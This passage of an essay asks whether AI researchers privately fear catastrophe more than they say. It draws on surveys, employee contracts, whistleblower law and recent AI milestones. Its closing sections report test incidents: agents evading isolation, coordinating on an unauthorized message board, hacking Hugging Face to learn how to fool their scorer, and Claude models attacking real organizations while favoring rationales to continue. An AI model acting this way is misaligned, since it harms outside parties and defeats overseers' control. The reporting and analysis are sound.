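| Recombinant DNA | A few biologists | Reluctance to involve the public | The Singer and Söll letter, 1973 | 10 months to a pause; 33 months to federal rules |
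| Ozone | Two chemists | Uncertainty and industry resistance | Their paper and press conference, 1974 | 4 years to an American spray-can ban; 13 years to a treaty |
| Challenger | Engineers at Thiokol | Managers and an impatient customer | An investigation after seven deaths | None in time; 32 months to a safer booster |

Recombinant DNA and ozone fit gradual escalation, although the discovery of the ozone hole sped up the escalation over ozone. Challenger fits suppression until disaster, subject to Vaughan's reservation. Fission is a mixed case. Szilard's warnings spread from one colleague to the next, as Grace would expect, but they did not lead to secrecy until the German advance in 1940 changed people's minds about the risks of openness.

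None of the four cases had a single alarm that everyone accepted before the harm occurred. The ozone hole came closest, but it was a sign of damage already done. Grace suggests the bombing of Hiroshima as a natural moment for the whole world to take the risk of atomic weapons seriously together, but three days later Japan had not surrendered, and the United States bombed Nagasaki. So Yudkowsky was right that such alarms are rare. In three of the cases, though, people acted without one, so a warning can still lead to action when there is no such alarm.

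Fear of embarrassment was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. Fermi and Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible, DuPont had a business to protect, and Thiokol's managers had an important customer to please. An event that made worry respectable would have done little to remove these obstacles. It might have helped at the New Hampshire conference, where many scientists preferred a private letter, but concern already spread more easily there than in the other cases.

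The speed of the response seems to have depended more on how much people had to give up and how many of them had to agree than on how good the evidence was. Biologists paused their work over a danger nobody had observed, because the pause was short and a few respected people could arrange it. Governments took thirteen years to limit CFCs, even though the theory was sound from the start. In 1939, a single laboratory in Paris defeated an agreement among all the others. Delaying the Challenger launch by a day or two would have been enough, but the people who wanted the delay could not order it.

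### The warnings that nobody remembers

All four cases are famous, and cases become famous when the experts' fears come true or lead to action, so we can't use them to estimate how often worried experts are right. The forecasts have the same problem. People repeat Wilbur Wright's remark that nobody would fly for fifty years because he flew two years later. An inventor who said the same thing in 1801 would have been right about airplanes, and his remark would have been forgotten.

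The record of hidden worries is biased in a similar way, because investigators read a company's memos after a crash, but nobody looks for the fears engineers put in memos before a safe flight. Hundreds of the shuttle's parts could have destroyed it if they failed, and engineers had doubts about several of them. Boisjoly's memo stands out now because we know which part failed. Before the launch, a NASA official would have had to pick it out from many other concerns, some of which turned out to be groundless.

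The alarm over recombinant DNA may have been exaggerated. The escaped tumor bacteria that people feared never appeared, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules within three years. Watson came to regard the whole affair as a mistake. Berg continued to defend it, arguing that nobody could have known the risks beforehand and that the precautions had earned the public's trust. Both could be right, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. But the danger that drew the quickest and smoothest response of the four was probably the least serious.

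Frederick Soddy's warning is a clearer example of exaggeration. Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" and might need only a suitable detonator to return to chaos. He was right that atoms contain an enormous amount of energy but wrong that the planet could explode, because ordinary rock cannot sustain such a reaction. Rutherford joked about the same possibility that year, and people came to associate him with the idea that "some fool in a laboratory" might blow up the universe.

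No government acted on Soddy's warning, so it did little direct harm. But for the next thirty years, newspapers went on predicting limitless energy or the end of the world. Badash and colleagues think irritation with this kind of speculation probably provoked Rutherford's remark about moonshine. If so, the exaggerated talk that Soddy helped start may have made it a little harder for Szilard to get a hearing.

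## Do AI researchers worry more than they say, and what keeps them quiet?

Outsiders can't read AI researchers' messages the way historians have read Szilard's letters, so the best substitute is an anonymous survey, in which researchers can admit they are worried without their colleagues finding out.

### A median of 5%

Grace and various colleagues have run three surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They ask respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

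| Year | Researchers who answered | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

Respondents to the 2016 survey were hopeful on the whole. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports their median probabilities as 25% for a good outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

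In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked 1,321 people for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%, and the average was 16% because a minority gave much higher numbers. Another 661 people answered a version of the question about humans being unable to control advanced AI, with a median of 10% and an average of 19%.

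Taken literally, these answers contradict each other. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The survey assigned people to the two wordings at random, and the groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The second wording probably made people think of a particular scenario. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. So the 5% shows that many researchers don't dismiss extinction, but it's a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

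Worried people may also have been more willing to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of about 20,000 researchers invited in 2023. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster. But Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found, in the journal version of the 2023 paper, that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That check can't detect whether worried and calm people within a group responded at different rates.

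About 58% of those who answered the question on long-run outcomes gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who ignored the survey invitation thought the risk was zero, more than 1,500 published AI researchers would still put it at 5% or more, and about 1,000 at 10% or more, yet very few of them have ever said so in public.

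They may not have been hiding anything, though. In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Such a person can honestly tell a journalist that AI will probably turn out well, just as Fermi was honest when he called a 10% chance remote.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, ChatGPT came out and many well-known researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Yet answers to the extinction questions hardly changed, and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. This suggests that the letters revealed worries the signers already had. The evidence is weak because the signers were a small part of the field and may have changed their minds when others did not.

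### Newer surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part, and analyzed 4,260 responses. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%), jobs (7%) and hype (5%) each came up more often. Asked about the overall balance, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

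Each team has criticized the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's group focuses on existential threats, and that asking for a probability of extinction leaves people no room to describe the risk in another way. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only 4% of the people UCL invited ended up in its results, compared with 15% for her survey, and that the UCL team reports no effort to measure how this might have skewed the results. The UCL paper's 7.6% response rate includes people who started the survey but never finished it.

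The two results conflict less than they seem to. Somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry more about fraud this year. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar mixture of views among 111 AI experts. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

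People who work on the most advanced systems seem more worried than the field as a whole. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, promising them anonymity. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Interviewees at leading companies were less skeptical than academics about whether AI could improve itself explosively. But the interviewers had invited 182 people, many of them because they had written or thought about this subject.

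The most recent result suggests that worry has grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much to measure the change. If worry has grown, some of the people who spoke out in 2026 had changed their minds rather than revealed a fear they already held. The 2023 survey is still the usual benchmark for estimates of extinction risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used it that November to judge the answers of 241 AI models.

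### What researchers think their colleagues think

These surveys measure private worry, but pluralistic ignorance also requires people to be wrong about what others believe. To detect it, a survey needs questions about both what respondents believe and what they think others believe. If 40% of researchers are worried and they guess that 40% are, they may keep quiet for other reasons, but not because they misjudge how many of their colleagues are worried.

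A few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced chatbots. Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), reports results from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Each of them agreed or disagreed with a list of statements and guessed what share of the field would agree with each one.

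Researchers can evidently misjudge their colleagues' views even when they talk to each other constantly. On average, those surveyed guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought existing methods, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also guessed that about half wanted more ideas from neighboring sciences, when 82% did.

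But they made no such mistake about AGI. When asked whether understanding AGI and its risks should be a priority for the field, 58% said yes, and they guessed that their colleagues were also split near the middle. Just over a third (36%) thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and the paper reports no large misjudgment of colleagues' views there either. Where researchers did misjudge the general mood, they overestimated their colleagues' gloom, while Yudkowsky's argument requires that they underestimate it. Nearly nine in ten thought their field was good for the world, and they underestimated their colleagues' agreement by more than 15 percentage points.

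In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Most (56%) said they disagreed moderately or a lot. This was close to the right question, but it was about dates rather than danger, and the researchers didn't ask whether respondents expected AI sooner or later than others did.

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers how likely their colleagues think extinction is, or asked staff at the leading companies to predict one another's views on AI risk. So nobody has shown that pluralistic ignorance about AI risk exists among the people who matter most to the fire alarm hypothesis. The best evidence, from 2022, is against it for one part of the field.

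### What insiders say about the gap

The main evidence from inside the companies is what employees say about each other. The most direct is Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

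If both men are right, the people who know most are the least candid in public. This would be worse than ordinary caution, because others sensibly defer to those who know more. A junior researcher or a member of Congress who hears a chief scientist sound relaxed will take it as evidence that there is little to fear. But seniority may not reflect knowledge. People who were already worried about AI founded Anthropic, so its most senior staff may have arrived with that view.

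Other employees backed Coxon up. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers" in a post that Zeteo collected. But replies to a famous post are a poor sample, because people who think a colleague is exaggerating have little to gain by saying so at the time. Coxon himself said that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which would mean that many of them were calm rather than secretly terrified.

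The employees who spoke up also gave higher risk estimates than the survey medians. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Nolan notes that this is close to the 10% median for loss of control in the 2022 survey, but that question had no deadline. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years, the median was 5%.

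### Contracts and shares

Legal agreements kept some employees quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth. Kokotajlo, who had written about warning shots in 2020, left OpenAI that April and refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

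OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take shares back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the agreements, except where the promise not to criticize was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his shares. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not use them to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

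On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked them not to punish employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

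The list of signatories suggests how much a job affects what people will say. Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at the company the letter listed for him.

The episode is also a rough test of how much the contracts mattered. If they had been the main reason people kept quiet, many former OpenAI employees would probably have spoken out in the summer of 2024. Some did, but far fewer than in the rush of September 2026. The contracts had silenced a few people who were ready to speak, and most of the others also had other reasons to keep quiet.

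Money can keep people quiet even when no contract requires silence. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years. A researcher granted $8 million in shares that vest equally over four years would give up $6 million if she left or lost her job after one year. The pressure grows when a company is about to go public, because staff can then expect to sell their shares for cash. Before going public, companies also usually tell employees to say little in public about the business, because securities law restricts how companies may promote their shares.

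Anthropic was in this position in September 2026. Nolan reported that it was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading in November. Hubinger, Marks and others spoke out despite the money at stake. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. His claim can't be tested, because there is no way to trade shares for safety. We also can't tell how many people decided to wait until they had sold their shares before speaking out.

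### Secrecy, ridicule and rivals

Employees of AI companies also promise to keep technical and commercial information secret, which most people would think reasonable. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams, for what it considered a leak. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a document about preparing for AGI, then shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He had earlier written to the board about what he saw as weak security. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

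A researcher can usually say she is afraid without breaking a promise of confidentiality, but she can't always say why. If ten employees announce they are worried and none can describe what they saw, outsiders can't tell whether the employees have ten separate pieces of evidence or all heard about the same one. The problem may get worse if AI becomes able to do AI research and companies keep it for internal use. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, ten expected companies to do this, and only four expected them to release it.

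There is less evidence for the cause Yudkowsky stressed, the fear of looking foolish. Coxon's remark about executives fits it. In 2023, 55% of researchers who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI risks said those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have had the general public in mind. Still, a young researcher who voiced such concerns could expect some of her colleagues to think she had misunderstood her own subject, and her colleagues include the people who hire her and review her papers.

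Other employees stay quiet because they believe their company is the least bad of the AI companies. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. Someone who believes this may worry that if they leave, a less careful person will take over their work, or that a public warning will hurt their company and help less careful rivals. Staff at several companies can hold this belief at once, but it can be true of at most one company. Staying also benefits them financially, so it is hard to know how much the belief influences their decision.

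The last reason is that some researchers doubt speaking up would help. Several researchers had resigned with public warnings before Coxon did, and the companies kept building more powerful systems. Many researchers also have no remedy to recommend. The people Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether governments should draw red lines (limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them), and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Someone who expects a warning to end her career and change nothing has a good reason to keep quiet, even if she is certain of the danger and not embarrassed by it.

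### What the law protects

*A Right to Warn* argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help AI workers, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations. Building a dangerous AI system may not break any law. Since then, California and the European Union have extended some protection to AI workers, and members of Congress have proposed more.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
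|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the company |
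| EU whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases |

SB 53 goes further than most whistleblower laws because it protects some reports about lawful conduct. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose the danger. Companies may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on their reports. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

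SB 53 has severe limits, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as help with making a biological weapon or an AI system escaping its developer's control. A researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast toward superintelligence may have no specific danger to point to. The law also covers few people. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he probably would not have qualified. Hubinger probably would have, but the law does not protect posts on social media, so it would not have covered what he did in September.

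The federal bill would cover many more workers, and it would stop companies from making them sign away their rights or take complaints to private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. It would also require a "substantial and specific" danger, and it would not protect someone who went straight to the press.

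Of the three, only European law can protect a worker who warns the public. She may do so if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think the public is in imminent or obvious danger. The AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so carelessness that would be lawful elsewhere can be a breach in Europe. But the act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, the stage that worries many insiders most. It is also unclear how much European rules would help someone who works in San Francisco for an American employer.

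Anthropic's stock listing may have accidentally given its employees some additional protection for speaking up. American law forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report shareholder fraud to the government or a supervisor. If such a company told investors that its safeguards worked, the law would protect an employee who had good reason to think this was a lie and reported it. It would not protect her for reporting that the company had openly admitted it had no plan to control superintelligence and carried on anyway.

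None of these laws protects an employee who tells the public that her company's lawful plans could kill everyone. She has to rely on the company's tolerance or on its wish to avoid the embarrassment of firing her.

### Perhaps the quiet ones are calm

A simpler explanation than concealment is that researchers who show no alarm mostly feel none. Ananya Karanam, a member of the UCL team, argues this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". One respondent wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and was concerned instead about how people would use much less capable systems.

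These answers were confidential, so fear of colleagues or employers is unlikely to explain them. Many researchers have also had an obvious reason to be calm. In an AAAI survey of 475 members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone who believes that isn't hiding a fear, and the advances of 2026 are more likely to change her mind than to make her more candid.

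Some of this calm comes from not having looked into the question. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Of all the experts he surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. This doesn't show that learning about these ideas makes people worry, since people who already worry are more likely to read about them. But researchers who don't know the ideas are more likely to be quiet because they see no danger than because they are hiding their worry, and their silence is weak evidence that AI is safe.

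The contrary view is strongest for the profession as a whole. About three-quarters of the people UCL surveyed worked at universities or research organizations. The view is weaker for the few thousand people who build the most advanced systems, because they have more to lose by speaking, their colleagues describe them as frightened, and the large surveys include very few of them.

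## Will any AI advance or accident be a clear sign?

Researchers who are calm because they think AGI is far away may expect to start worrying when it gets closer. That plan works only if they can tell when it is close. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think they can't.

### Why experts may not see it coming

A new technology can look decades away to the people who are about to build it. Yudkowsky's examples, Fermi and Wilbur Wright, are less reliable as history than he thought, but the argument doesn't depend on them. When an engineer says that a machine is fifty years off, she often means only that she can't see how to build it. That may still be true two years before somebody succeeds, so it is little evidence of when the machine will be built.

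The average researcher may also be the wrong person to ask, because the timing of a breakthrough depends on when the best-informed team is ready. Three months before his nuclear reactor first ran, Fermi could see how to build it, while physicists outside the secret project may still have thought it was decades away.

A leading researcher's own work won't become easy enough to serve as a warning, either. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But a leading researcher's job is to do whatever is still difficult, so her work will feel difficult however far the field advances.

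Impressive feats can also mislead. Suppose researchers list twenty tasks that seem to require general intelligence. They will be wrong about a few, and a machine is likely to manage those first, perhaps by a method that is useless for the rest. An early success may therefore be better evidence that researchers misjudged the task than that AI is approaching general intelligence.

The two answers Yudkowsky got from his conference panel are examples of this. One panelist doubted that within two years a robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other answer concerned Winograd schemas, sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" means the ladder, but if the last word is "short", "it" means the van. Programs were getting 50% to 60% of these right, hardly better than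 guessing, and the panelist was quite confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in two years.

That forecast was correct. A program reached about 70% within months, and the best scores were still near that level when the two years ended. But by the end of 2019, programs were scoring 90%. Few people took this as a sign of AGI. Researchers instead asked whether the programs had acquired common sense, which the test was supposed to measure, or had found a way to pass without it. So an expert could predict progress two years ahead but not much further, and the feat lost most of its significance once a machine had achieved it.

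### From chess to chatbots

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, he decided instead that chess did not require thought. Deep Blue won a full match the next year. Yudkowsky also thinks Deep Blue mostly taught people about chess, and he is probably right, since its methods were of little use for anything else.

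AlphaGo was harder to dismiss because it learned Go by fairly general methods. Yudkowsky raised his estimate of how far existing techniques could go, but he couldn't infer from this when AGI would arrive. He wrote that we would need to watch a thousand Earths to learn whether a computer's victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. Grace and colleagues ran their first survey a few months after the match. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2061, which hardly suggests that the profession saw the match as a warning.

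ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 are a better test, because Yudkowsky had described something like them. He wrote that some leading scientists would believe AGI was near once AI seemed smart in conversation, and joked that by then it would already be AGI. He was wrong about the second part, because ChatGPT could hold a sensible conversation in November 2022 but couldn't do most people's jobs. The scientists therefore got their sign before AGI arrived. Microsoft researchers who had tried GPT-4 wrote in 2023 that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI. Critics replied that such systems were "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them.

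Expert opinion did move this time. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task changed only from 2061 to 2060. In the fall of 2023 it was 2047. But this thirteen-year shift is smaller than the effect of changing the question. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar gap in the 2016 results and concluded that respondents weren't basing their dates on any real model. Even as guesses, though, the dates responded to evidence. Researchers now expected powerful AI sooner, but they did not think it more dangerous.

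The change was also uneven. *AI #162*, a news roundup from the spring of 2026, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's impression that American elites had largely stopped dismissing AI as hype. He thought that many academics still did, and that most governments of middle-sized powers still believed progress was hitting a wall. That July, Altman announced on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI starts changing the world faster than people can follow. He expected it to be "hugely positive". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argued that he was wrong. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of disagreement close to the end, but he had expected the heads of AI laboratories to insist that AGI was far away.

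### The Riemann hypothesis

Results in mathematics have most challenged the idea that AI succeeds only at tasks that turn out to be easy. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A skeptic could still discount that result because contest problems are designed to have short solutions, but in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

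Two months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

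Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner the night before whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that people should no longer be sure of such things. Yudkowsky pointed out that a week earlier, forecasters had expected the proof in 2035. This is much better evidence that a breakthrough can look distant just before it happens than Wilbur Wright's grumbling is.

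In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky said that people could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but that this result was different. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test of success, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb, though the same equipment might be able to enrich it further.

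The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not be the clear sign that he ruled out in 2017, because people can accept that the problem was hard and the proof is correct, and still disagree about what it means for AGI. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when they realized that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. But a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can practice against an exact standard, and there is no such standard for running a company or negotiating a treaty. A skeptic can also point to Alpöge's part in the work, or to the lack of a readable proof. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Alpöge's attempt to produce one came to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

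The hypothesis was also a weaker alarm than Yudkowsky's description suggests. People may have named it in advance, but no group of experts had agreed on what they would do once it was proved. No survey has yet shown whether the proof changed experts' views about AI risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A milestone shows what AI systems can do, but an accident can also show what they will do without being asked, which is closer to what worries Yudkowsky.

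In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and broke into some of the company's own research systems, then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

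Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the records with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of bounds. They joined anyway, because it seemed useful to the group and because they tended to help their "peers". None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check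 they were trying to defeat.

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they said they had disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. Readers of *Brief independent investigation* complained that the investigators could not test the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

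The phrase "warning shot" caught on quickly. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) appeared the day after OpenAI admitted its role. OpenAI adopted the phrase in August, reasoning that capable agents without proper safeguards could now evade technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It added that many other developers' models would soon be as capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and subtitled one of his roundups that summer, *AI #179 Part 2*, "Hearing The Fire Alarm".

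OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

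This resembles the smoke-filled room experiment, but embarrassment may not have played a part. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Like the NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch, they lacked information that others in the organization already had.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September, the company disclosed a fourth incident. Each time, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

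| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
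| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another such case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that case, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Meta disclosed a further case on August 6.

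In July, Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this judgment on September 9 because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognize a real system.

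The company now says the models behaved this way because they pursued the task recklessly and favored explanations that would allow them to continue. It also says the models worked alone, pursued no goal beyond the exercise, and never tried to hide what they did.

Anthropic reached different conclusions about the same three incidents six weeks apart. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a sign of danger will be open to dispute, but further study narrowed the disagreement. The second conclusion is also easier to believe because it was less comfortable for the company.

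### Misaligned agents or an unlocked door?

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) made the best case that the Hugging Face break-in was ordinary negligence. She argues that OpenAI disabled its safeguards, set up its containment badly, and then described the failure in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. She doesn't think the company staged the incident, but she worries that if lawmakers accept its version, they will regulate imaginary rogue machines instead of careless companies. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, found the episode troubling but made similar points about the missing safeguards and the hint of marketing.

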